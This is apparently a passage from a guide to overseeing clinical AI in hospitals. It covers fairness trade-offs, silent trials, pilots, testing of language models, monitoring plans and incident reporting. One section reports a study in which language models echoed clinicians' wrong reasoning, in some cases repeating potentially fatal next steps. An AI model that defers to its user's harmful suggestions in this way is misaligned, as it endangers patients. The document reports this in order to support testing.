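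Even with plenty of data, a committee may find a tool fair by one measure and unfair by another. In an invented example, a sepsis score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both group A and group B, but sepsis is twice as common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 |
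| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 30% |

Patients with sepsis have the same chance of an alert in both groups, and so do patients without it. But an alert means less in group B, and nurses may learn to take alerts about those patients less seriously. The reason is in the formula for positive predictive value, which includes prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

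To make alerts equally reliable while still catching 40 patients in group B, the score could give only 45 false alerts there. Its specificity would be about 95% in group B and 90% in group A, so patients without sepsis in group A would get false alarms about twice as often. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that such criteria cannot all be met at once when prevalence differs between groups. Perfect prediction would avoid the conflict, but no sepsis score is close to that.

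The committee therefore has to choose which inequality would do the most damage. Roy and colleagues suggest basing the choice on what staff do with the score. For sepsis, they would compare the share of missed cases in each group at a fixed rate of alarms, because delayed treatment can be fatal. Unequal false alarms matter more for a score that predicts death in intensive care than for a sepsis score, because a false alarm could lead doctors to discuss limiting treatment with the family of a patient who would have survived.

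Using a different threshold for each group can narrow a gap in sensitivity. In Roy and colleagues' tests on artificial data, this reduced the combined gap in missed cases and false alarms in all 48 runs. Recalibrating the score separately for each group made the predicted risks more accurate but narrowed the combined gap in only 19 runs.

Separate thresholds also mean that two patients with the same estimated risk can get different care because they belong to different groups. US law prohibits discrimination in healthcare by race, sex, age and other characteristics, so a hospital should get legal advice before setting thresholds this way. Collecting better data on the disadvantaged group is less contentious, since it may make the score more accurate for that group without making it less accurate for others. Equal performance across groups is a poor goal on its own, because a hospital could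 achieve it by missing more cases in the group the tool serves well.

The committee should choose its measure of fairness before seeing the results. Otherwise a vendor or an enthusiastic department can pick one that makes the tool look fair.

### Running the tool silently

A silent evaluation can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto trained on ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for a blockage. The model's area under the curve was 0.90 on a randomly chosen fifth of the original data. When they ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the area under the curve was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

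The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blocked right kidney. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the figure only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the figure to 0.85. The first test could not have revealed this because all its images were JPEGs.

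The researchers then retrained the model using data from the first silent trial. That trial could no longer serve as an independent test, so they ran a second one on new patients. The area under the curve was 0.91 and sensitivity was 97%, but specificity was only 54%, so the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys without a blockage.

The subgroup results are weak support for the model's safety, although Kwong and colleagues cited sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup as evidence for it. Sensitivity for girls was 100%, with a reported confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but this was based on six blocked kidneys. An exact calculation gives an interval of about 54% to 100%. Sensitivity for infants with both kidneys swollen was also 100%, based on one blocked kidney. One postal area had no sensitivity figure.

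*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* says a silent evaluation should also measure how often data are missing, how long the tool takes to produce an output, and how often it is run on patients it was not built for. The committee can use the results to plan staffing. If a sepsis score flags 18% of admissions, as Epic's original model did in Michigan, a hospital with 5,000 admissions a year will have about 900 patients to check, or two or three a day.

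Hiding the output also keeps treatment prompted by alerts from distorting the results. Once staff act on alerts, early treatment may prevent the illness that the tool predicted, and a correct alert then looks like a false one. But some of the hidden alerts will be correct, and staff might have used them to help a patient. If a silent evaluation is extended for years to collect enough cases from a small group, more patients may miss that help.

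Silent evaluation, in which clinicians do not see a tool's output, cannot measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which describes an NHS evaluation of a chest X-ray tool, lists the absence of automation bias as a safety benefit of hiding the results. Hiding them did have that benefit, but it also meant the evaluation could not show how radiologists would behave once they saw the results.

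Running a tool silently doesn't show how many cancers a radiologist will find when she uses it. Suppose she finds 90 of 100 cancers alone, and the tool finds 85 in a silent test. Together they might find 96 if she keeps looking carefully and the tool catches some of what she misses, or only 87 if she spends less time on images the tool labels normal.

### What reviews of the evidence have found

Silent trials are becoming more common. *STEP* (2026), an article about software for running them in pathology, cites a review that found 75 in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials differ widely in terminology and reporting, and that no formal guidance for them exists.

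El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development, several of which ran tools silently or in stages. Good results on old data often failed to hold up in new settings. The review does not include a count of silent evaluations that compared subgroups, so it cannot show whether such comparisons are routine or rare. Most of the studies came from high-income countries, and radiology was overrepresented.

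Research on reducing bias has hardly reached this stage. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. All 35 compared groups of patients: 28 examined race or ethnicity, eight gender and six age. None tested its strategy in a silent evaluation or in live care. Someone who reads only the abstract could be misled, because it says that most strategies belonged to the "algorithm development and silent evaluation stages".

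About 86% of the studies reported that their remedy worked, but each used its own criteria, and these differed too much to compare. None had asked patients or other affected people how large a reduction in bias would matter. The review's classification of at least one study is also questionable. It lists the audit of the cost-based score as one of the two studies with no observable effect, but that audit reported that a new target cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

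A committee should treat a vendor's statement that it has "mitigated bias" as a reason to test the tool locally. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that fairness studies covered few medical fields and mostly compared performance between groups, so a committee reviewing a tool in a field those studies did not cover may find no relevant research.

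### Trying the tool with staff

A pilot is the first test in which the tool's output can affect patients. The best design compares staff who see the output with staff who don't, including on cases where the tool is wrong. The hospital can then count how often staff change a correct decision to an incorrect one. El Arab and colleagues describe a study of brain scans in which AI assistance improved diagnosis on average but also led readers to change some correct decisions, which the average alone would not have shown.

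Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, combined a pilot with silent running. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' work during a visit and shows red, yellow or green alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without these alerts. The tool ran for both groups, so Penda could compare how many alerts each group's work triggered, including those hidden from clinicians.

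Before the main evaluation, Penda held an induction period in which clinicians got used to the tool and the team improved it based on their feedback. The evaluation ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025. A safety review found no case in which a recommendation directly caused harm. This is reassuring, but seven weeks is short, and Penda's managers were encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Staff at a hospital that simply switches on a similar tool may use it less, or less carefully.

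Small pilots are bad at ruling out rare injuries. If a pilot with 300 patients finds no serious injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that used the tool for all of its 5,000 admissions a year would have 50 injured patients annually. The committee should decide before the pilot starts what would stop it, and expand it in steps.

### Testing language models

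Language models need different tests from risk scores, because their answers can be partly right. According to Ko (2026), the controls needed for predictive tools include calibration, thresholds and the number of alerts, while those for generative tools include clear limits on the task, traceable sources, checks for hallucinations and version control.

*RESPClinBench* (2026), a test of language models in respiratory medicine, recommends combining several kinds of marking. A list of required actions shows what the model left out, and a detailed scoring guide covers qualities like clear priorities and agreement with medical guidelines. Markers also flag dangerous errors separately. Without that flag, a summary that gets 19 of 20 facts right but leaves out a blood thinner would score 95%, and the committee could miss the danger.

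Averages can also hide errors concentrated in a few patients. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* makes this point about models that help review medication for kidney disease. If a drug becomes unsafe below a certain level of kidney function, the committee should include many test cases just above and just below that level, even though only a small share of patients are that close to it.

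Test cases can also partly make up for a shortage of patients in small groups. In a week, a hospital can write hundreds of pairs of cases that are identical except for the patient's race, sex or language, and compare the model's answers. But this tests only whether the model reacts to the changed detail. It would not reveal that real patients in one group have shorter or less accurate records, which could make the model's answers worse.

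Testing a model alone is not enough if staff will discuss cases with it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 difficult published cases, running each simulation repeatedly. Each model first answered alone and then saw a clinician's reasoning. When an expert's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, the models included it an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this improvement probably came from copying the expert's list.

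When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it less often than when they had worked alone, by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for the best model. The clinician's notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that experts had judged potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Newer models have replaced these, so the exact rates are out of date, but a committee can still use the method by including a doctor's wrong suggestions in its test cases and checking whether the model repeats them. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy they had lost.

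Silent evaluation suits some language models better than others. Penda's tool could run in the background because it worked from what clinicians entered during the visit. A chat tool has nothing to answer until someone types a question, and the next question depends on the tool's reply. A hospital can test a chat tool on realistic questions in a simulation, then let a small group of staff use it while reviewers check the conversations.

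The hospital also has to test the exact product its staff will use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that the provider may release a new model, the hospital may change its instructions to the model, and the documents the model draws on may change. Any of these could alter the answers. *RESPClinBench* recommends recording the exact version and settings, and repeating the validation after every update. A fixed set of test cases makes this practical, although the hospital should add new cases regularly in case developers tune the model to the old ones. The purchase contract can require the vendor to announce a new version early enough for the hospital to rerun the tests.

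## Watching a tool in use and reporting incidents

A pilot of a few weeks cannot show how well a tool will work two years later, so a hospital needs a monitoring plan, which sets out what staff will measure after launch and what they will do if the results are bad. It also needs a way for staff to report mistakes that the measurements miss.

### What goes into a monitoring plan

Stanford Health Care monitors whether a tool's software is running properly, how well the tool performs and what effect it has. Keyes, Chen and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025) that Stanford's framework is based on a duty to take specific actions when a tool doesn't behave as intended. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, recommends deciding in advance who is responsible, which results they must escalate, and when to recalibrate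 the tool, return to an earlier version or retire it.

The table gives an invented plan for a sepsis score. The hospital has 5,000 admissions a year, 7% of patients develop sepsis, and the score's sensitivity was 80% at launch.

| Measure | How often | Who looks | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late data | Daily | IT specialist | A key test result missing for 15% of patients | Repair the data feed, pause alerts if this takes more than a day |
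| Number of alerts and share dismissed | Weekly | Senior ward nurse | Either rises by half | Review 20 recent alerts |
| Sensitivity | Quarterly | Data scientist and clinical lead | Below 70% | Investigate within a week |
| Sensitivity by subgroup | Yearly | Hospital AI committee | 15 points below other patients | Add manual checks for that group |
| Serious injury linked to the score | At once | Doctor on call for the score | One case | Pause alerts until someone has reviewed the case |

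These limits are judgement calls. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists which measures should trigger action as an open research question. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. It also recommends looking at clusters of dismissed alerts and at requests for IT help, which can reveal problems before anyone has measured the tool's accuracy.

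The people in the third column need different skills. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, reports that some hospitals make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. All three may want the tool to succeed, so someone else should check their work. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a paper from Duke University's health policy institute and Duke Health, recommends a separate oversight team that shares as few members as possible with the team that runs the tool.

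The plan also has to name someone who can switch the tool off. If that takes a committee vote, a fault that appears on Friday night may affect patients all weekend. It is safer to let the doctor on call pause the alerts immediately and leave permanent removal to the committee. Joyce and colleagues also want a substitute procedure ready before launch. For the sepsis score, nurses could go back to checking every patient by hand once a shift, if the hospital has enough nurses and they still know how.

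The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says most health systems don't have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, especially of outcomes such as deaths. Joyce and colleagues would accept simple user feedback and occasional reviews for low-risk tools, which would leave more time for tools that can seriously injure someone.

### Drift, and an example of a breach

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it. A sepsis score could drift if the hospital opens a cancer ward, whose patients often have abnormal blood counts without sepsis. It could also drift if doctors start ordering a blood test earlier, so that the result no longer means what it meant in the training data.

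A tool's performance can fall without any obvious change in the data, and some changes in the data are harmless. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and drops in performance. The test for changed data is faster because it doesn't require waiting to learn which patients became ill. But a hospital that investigated every change would waste a lot of time on harmless ones.

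In an invented example, the laboratory renames its test for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis. The score doesn't recognise the new name and treats the result as missing. Over the next quarter 88 patients develop sepsis, and the score flags 57 of them, or 65%, which is below the 70% limit. The data scientist and clinical lead investigate, find the renamed test and have the IT specialist correct the fault. They then run the repaired score on the quarter's records and confirm that it would have flagged about 70 of the 88, so the fault left about 13 patients without a warning. The daily check for missing data would have caught it on the first day.

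Checking sensitivity every month would cause many false alarms because the hospital has only about 29 cases of sepsis a month. If the score's true sensitivity is still 80%, chance alone will push the monthly result below 70% about one month in nine, compared with about 1% of the time for the quarterly result. The quarterly check can still miss a real decline. If the true sensitivity fell to 65%, a given quarter would breach the limit about 83% of the time.

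Results in actual use also vary. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a tool for diagnosing covid-19 whose area under the curve was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. This variation could be due to drift or, if each period included few patients, chance.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a tool can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of devices or for one group of patients. Suppose a health system has two large hospitals with 150 sepsis cases each and a small one with 50. The score keeps catching 84% of cases at the large hospitals, but its sensitivity at the small one falls from 80% to 50%. Overall sensitivity drops only from 83% to 79%, which is still far above the limit, even though half the sepsis patients at the small hospital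 now get no alert.

### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

The sepsis score can also breach its limit because it is helping patients. In another invented example, the score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. It misses another 10 who develop sepsis. By acting on the alerts, staff prevent 24 of the 40 cases.

| | Alerts hidden | Staff act on alerts |
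|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 16 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 40% | 16% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 62% |

The score is as accurate as before, but 24 of its best warnings are now recorded as false alarms. A committee that looked only at sensitivity might switch off a tool that had prevented 24 cases of sepsis. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, of the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA, call this problem "confounding medical interventions" in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022).

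The opposite error is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes this error. If a score predicts that a patient will die and doctors limit treatment as a result, the patient may die because of the prediction, which then appears correct in the records.

One way around the problem is to judge the score only on patients who did not get preventive treatment, since treatment could not have changed their outcomes. But these patients are unusual, because most have low scores and doctors had some reason not to treat the few with high scores. The more staff trust the tool, the fewer high-scoring patients go untreated. If doctors treat half of 100 flagged patients, 50 remain to test the score on, but if they treat 95, only five remain, and collecting the same amount of evidence takes ten times as long. Feng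 and colleagues used simulations to examine how over-trust can delay the discovery that a model has got worse.

Their own method keeps a running total of evidence that the model's predictions no longer fit. Chance errors in both directions tend to cancel out, but a small, persistent error keeps raising the total until it crosses a limit. They demonstrated the method on a tool that estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The tool's calibration had worsened during the covid-19 pandemic.

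The hospital could instead hide a random selection of alerts and see what happens to those patients. This gives the cleanest comparison, but it withholds warnings from people who might need them. It would also be an experiment on patients, so the ethics board would probably have to review it. A small experiment would also give an imprecise estimate. If a hospital hides 5% of its 900 alerts a year, it hides 45. If six of those 45 patients develop sepsis, the estimated share of correct alerts is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 27%.

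Analysts can avoid hiding alerts by using ordinary records to estimate what would have happened without treatment. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses this approach using a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The hospital may arrange extra follow-up for those at high risk, which changes the outcome the model predicted. To correct for this, analysts have to assume that the records capture why some patients got extra follow-up and others did not. If a nurse arranged follow-up because a patient looked worried, and nobody recorded that, the estimate will be wrong and analysts may not be able to tell.

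For most hospitals, the sensible approach is to combine cheaper measures. They can track missing data and the distribution of the tool's scores, neither of which depends on whether treatment worked. Doctors can review a sample of charts and judge whether each patient already had signs of infection when the alert fired. The hospital can also track how long all its sepsis patients wait for antibiotics and how many die, although new staff or a bad flu season could change those numbers too.

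### From the ward to the committee

Suppose a patient on a surgical ward develops sepsis overnight and the score gives no alert. In the morning a nurse finds him confused, with low blood pressure, and reports that he was treated late. The hospital's safety team will probably ask about staffing and the handover between shifts, but it may never ask about the software.

Joyce and colleagues explain why ordinary safety reporting misses cases like this one. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but most clinical AI is invisible to them. Staff may not know that a tool is part of their work, or may blame something else for its error. Frequent software updates can change the risks without anyone on the ward knowing. A consistent error may also go unnoticed because nobody sees the correct result to compare it with. The cost-based score described earlier undervalued the needs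 of Black patients for years without producing a distinct incident for a nurse to report.

Duke Health's solution is to add an AI flag to the reporting form its staff already use. If the nurse marks the flag, an AI clinical reviewer and a member of the AI governance team join the normal safety review. They work with the score's clinical owner and its model owner, who is responsible for the technology. The reviewer records how severe the event was, its root cause, what could have happened and how to prevent a repeat. The two owners then make the changes. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance. Near misses go through the same process, which is useful because they are more common than injuries and can expose a fault before it hurts anyone.

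Complaints that are not about safety, such as that a tool is awkward to use or seems unfair, go into a separate database. Dashboards show committees how many problems each tool has caused and where. Duke adjusts the counts for how often staff use each tool, so that committees can compare them. Six reports about a tool that staff have used 3,000 times works out to 2 per 1,000 uses, while four reports about one they have used 500 times works out to 8, so the second tool needs attention first.

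The flag is easy to add and much better than the reporting form in the veterans' hospitals, which had no category for AI. But it still depends on the nurse suspecting the software, and when an alert fails to appear, nothing on the screen prompts that suspicion. Joyce and colleagues mention that some health systems use a stronger rule, under which governance staff or an AI specialist must review any report that might involve a clinical AI tool. A hospital could apply this rule by linking its reports to its list of tools. Every report of late sepsis treatment on a ward that uses the score would then go to the reviewer, whether or not the nurse had marked the flag.

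Joyce and colleagues also recommend teaching staff about each tool's known risks before they use it, adding a simple button for flagging strange output, and requiring vendors to highlight any update that may affect safety. These proposals are sensible but largely untested. They come from discussions with health systems, AI developers and regulators, including a workshop in September 2025. Economou works for the Duke programme that the paper presents as an example. The paper does not report how many events staff have flagged or whether the reviews prevented any harm.

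Duke's published steps also don't include telling the patient that AI was involved, although the hospital's general rules on medical errors may require it. In *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, proposes a framework that includes incident investigation, communication with patients and ways for them to seek redress. Agyei presents these as proposals, not duties the law already imposes everywhere.

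### Searching for faults without waiting for a report

A hospital can also search for faulty alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small team at Mayo Clinic did this with reporting tools built into its electronic records. The team examined about 1,500 different alerts that had interrupted hospital staff between January and June 2023, and counted how often staff closed each one without acting. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of these dismissals.

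The team showed the worst alerts to a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff. One alert, meant to make nurses request a suicide assessment, had appeared 141,431 times, and nurses had dismissed it 98% of the time. The panel said this was because a diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's list of problems could trigger it, even if the patient had come in for something else. A nurse who dismisses an alert like this dozens of times may also dismiss it for a patient who is in danger.

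The number of dismissals was steady for eight of the 11 alerts and rose sharply for the other three. One of those three warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. At its peak it accounted for almost a tenth of all dismissals, and the panel didn't know why they had jumped in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent changes to it. Interviews with ward staff revealed that Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. The alert's designers had meant it for infection control administrators, and the bedside nurses who now received it thought the task was outside their job.

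This illustrates drift well, because a hospital policy changed while the software stayed the same. The dashboard showed when the problem began but not why, so the team had to talk to nurses. The team recommended sending the alert silently to the administrators instead of interrupting the nurses.

The audit has limits as a guide to monitoring AI. The alerts it describes follow fixed rules and don't learn from data. A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that an alert is faulty, because staff may be ignoring good advice. Al Wahsh and colleagues also give no figures from after the redesign. A search for dismissed alerts cannot find an alert that should have appeared but didn't, which was the problem for the patient on the surgical ward.

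### What is known about oversight after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI website, concludes that human oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

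The finding is much weaker than that. Yesil doesn't name the review, its authors or its journal, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal oversight. A hospital may also have oversight that the study doesn't mention, since researchers often describe a tool's development and leave out its maintenance. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate review, found that researchers report the involvement of clinical staff inconsistently and often selectively. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and left nothing out, the true share of projects with formal oversight could be as high as about 22%.

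Duke and Stanford have formal monitoring, and in the 2024 national survey most hospitals that used predictive AI reported checking models after launch. Yesil's report is still plausible as an account of what researchers publish. If journals rarely publish how hospitals oversee their tools, other hospitals have few examples to follow.

Manufacturers often don't plan to monitor their tools after launch. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found such a plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

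Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, give some evidence of how often devices fail. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (about 6%) were involved in 182 recalls, most commonly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation, which suggests that hospitals should watch new devices closely. The true share may be lower, because devices authorised in 2024 had not been on the market long enough to have a late recall.

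Counting recalls misses most of the harms a hospital has to worry about. A recall can happen only after someone notices a fault and traces it to the product. If a score fails at one hospital because the laboratory renamed a test, that would probably not lead to a recall, and many note-writing tools are not regulated as devices. Safety databases could reveal more, but only if reports identify the software, and the reports in the veterans' hospitals did not.

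### Can a clinician check every output?

Many hospitals rely on a simpler safeguard, in which a clinician reviews each output before acting on it. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and WHO all recommend this. The article calls the assumption behind it fragile, because clinicians who are already short of time must also supervise software whose reasoning they cannot see.

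Experiments support that concern. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
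|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A great deal | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the software's suggestion was wrong, even the best group misread more than half of the mammograms. The percentages may not apply to a real clinic, where the software should be wrong much less often than in 12 of 40 cases. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but each might be harder to catch because the radiologist would have less reason to expect it.

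A newer trial tested whether training solves the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with a control group who received only correct ones. All had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult the model. In a newsletter, Patel reports that the control group's diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% and the other group's was 14 percentage points lower. For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

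Patel calls this a reduction "from AI exposure", which is misleading because both groups were exposed to AI. The gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the control group got from right advice, so we can't tell from it whether the doctors would have done better without the model. Still, trained doctors who were free to ignore the model failed to correct many of its errors.

Showing doctors the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed blood diseases, saw a model's answer and tried again, then saw its reasoning and tried a third time. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than their first, or was worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds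 ratio from about 6 to nearly 5,900. The result also counts doctors whose answers stayed the same, some of whom may have been right to ignore the model.

Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, which might expose a wrong suggestion, but the doctor is also busier than a volunteer in an experiment.

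Clinician review is worth having because it catches some errors, but a hospital should not treat it as a substitute for monitoring. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) discusses the work of the law professor Nicholson Price, who argues that hospitals should give clinicians clear, limited duties that fit their workload. For example, a doctor might have to check the medicines and allergies in every drafted note against the original record, while an auditor checks the rest of the note in a small sample.

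Software can also direct attention to the riskiest outputs. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) describes a system that estimates the confidence of an AI tool that detects bleeding in brain scans, and warns the radiologist when it is low. This could make careful review more manageable, but radiologists may then look less carefully at the scans without a warning, some of which the tool will have misread with high confidence.

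A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to old cases and asking them to check those cases during training. If they miss half of the errors, the committee should assume that they miss a similar or larger share on the wards, where they are busy and not expecting a test.

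## Oversight above the single hospital

A hospital that finds a fault in its sepsis score can fix it for its own patients, but hundreds of other hospitals may be running the same software without knowing about the fault. Shared ethics boards, national committees, testing laboratories, accreditors and regulators could each do part of the checking for all these hospitals. But most of these bodies review documents and procedures, and few run the software themselves.

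### One ethics board for many hospitals

When several US institutions take part in the same federally funded study, section 46.114 of the Common Rule generally requires them to rely on a single ethics board for the American part. Exceptions include studies for which a law requires more than one board or the funding agency decides that a single board is unsuitable.

Suppose ten hospitals join the hypothetical sepsis trial and agree on one board. The board approves the protocol, the consent plan and the stopping rule for all ten, and reviews any later changes. Each hospital tells the board about local conditions, such as a ward with too few nurses to answer alerts at night. The board's approval covers only the trial, so each hospital's AI committee still decides whether staff may use the score afterwards.

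This arrangement should save time and avoid conflicting instructions, but it may not catch more flaws. Suppose each of ten ordinary boards has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in the protocol. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice it about 89% of the time. A single expert board with a 60% chance is three times as likely to notice the flaw as any one of the ten, but it will miss the flaw 40% of the time, compared with about 11% for the ten together.

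The comparison overstates how well the ten boards would do. They read the same protocol and may all lack the same expertise, so they would tend to miss the same flaws. Even a board that noticed a flaw could stop the trial only at its own hospital, whereas the single board's objection would apply at every hospital in the trial.

A single board is harder to arrange across borders. The Declaration of Helsinki requires approval in both the sponsoring country and the host country, and WHO recommends joint reviews and common standards to keep the decisions consistent. For research on social media, which may have no clear site, WHO suggests that the first board decide whether other countries need to approve it too. They might be involved, for example, if the research poses more than minimal risk or if there are plans to sell the product there.

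### National committees and shared laboratories

WHO also suggests that countries with little AI research set up one national ethics board that specialises in it, or share a regional board with their neighbours. This would make good use of the few available specialists. But WHO says that boards at universities with a lot of AI research may be better able to review it than government boards in places with little or none. A national board would therefore need members from those universities, possibly including foreign ones.

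New Zealand has created a national group that covers AI in routine care as well as research. The country had no specific regulation of AI or of software as a medical device when it merged 20 district health boards into one public health system. The group reviews requests to use the system's data for building or validating AI tools, and endorses proposals to put tools into use. It considers each proposal from technical, data, legal, ethical, equity, Māori, consumer and clinician perspectives.

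An internal AI laboratory supports the group. Its staff help the doctors or health services making a proposal to fill in a detailed questionnaire, and may test an existing tool's accuracy and bias on data from New Zealand patients. A small hospital can therefore get a test it couldn't afford to run alone.

WHO describes one of the group's cases, which arose after New Zealand legalised assisted dying in 2021 for people who meet certain criteria, including a terminal illness likely to end their life within six months. The law led to interest in an algorithm that could identify patients within that period. The algorithm turned out to be feasible and potentially accurate, but the group had concerns that an accuracy test would not have detected. It asked who would see the prediction and when, and how that might affect everyone involved in the patient's care. It also worried that doctors would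 come to rely on the prediction without realising it.

A registry can pool results without taking over anyone's decisions. Joyce and colleagues report that the American College of Radiology automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations, sends each organisation its own results and looks for trends across all of them. Pooling makes the biggest difference for small groups of patients. The hospital in the earlier example needed about two and a half years to gather enough sepsis cases to compare two groups, but ten such hospitals would need about three months. The registry would still have to report each site separately, because a good average can hide one hospital where the tool fails.

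### WHO's proposals for other overseers

WHO wants ethics boards to share the oversight of AI research, and it proposes larger roles for others who control something researchers need.

| Overseer | What it controls | What WHO suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Money | Make applicants identify AI risks, complete ethics training and disclose error rates | May care more about return on investment |
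| Data access committee | Health data | Check requests against ethical principles | No widely accepted rules, may overlook harm to groups |
| Journal | Publication | Ask for data or code, add ethics specialists as reviewers | Usually sees the work after it is finished |
| Regulator | Sale of the product | Check that researchers dealt with risks an ethics board had identified | Missing or understaffed in many countries |

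The data access committee is the most useful addition, because it can examine projects that are exempt from ethics review. In the United States, a team that trains a model on de-identified scans may never go before an ethics board, but it still has to get the scans from someone. The committee could ask what the model will predict, and refuse the data if that outcome is a poor measure of illness.

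Researchers may be able to get around a strict committee by applying to a more lenient one. WHO cites this concern about the European Health Data Space, a new system for sharing health records across the European Union. Critics also say that the national bodies that decide on access will have little power to refuse, because the rules allow secondary use of patient data "almost by default".

The regulator would connect two reviews that are now largely separate. If an ethics board had asked how nurses would find the sepsis patients whom the score misses, the regulator could check the answer before the product went on sale. Someone would have to send the board's questions to the regulator.

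These proposals would do little about a hospital that switches on a feature of software it already owns. The hospital needs no grant, shared dataset or journal article, and the feature may not need a regulator's approval either.

### Accreditation and certification

Accreditors inspect organisations against standards, so they can reach routine care that research overseers do not. The Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor of US hospitals, partnered in June 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. The partners hoped to spread good practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025).

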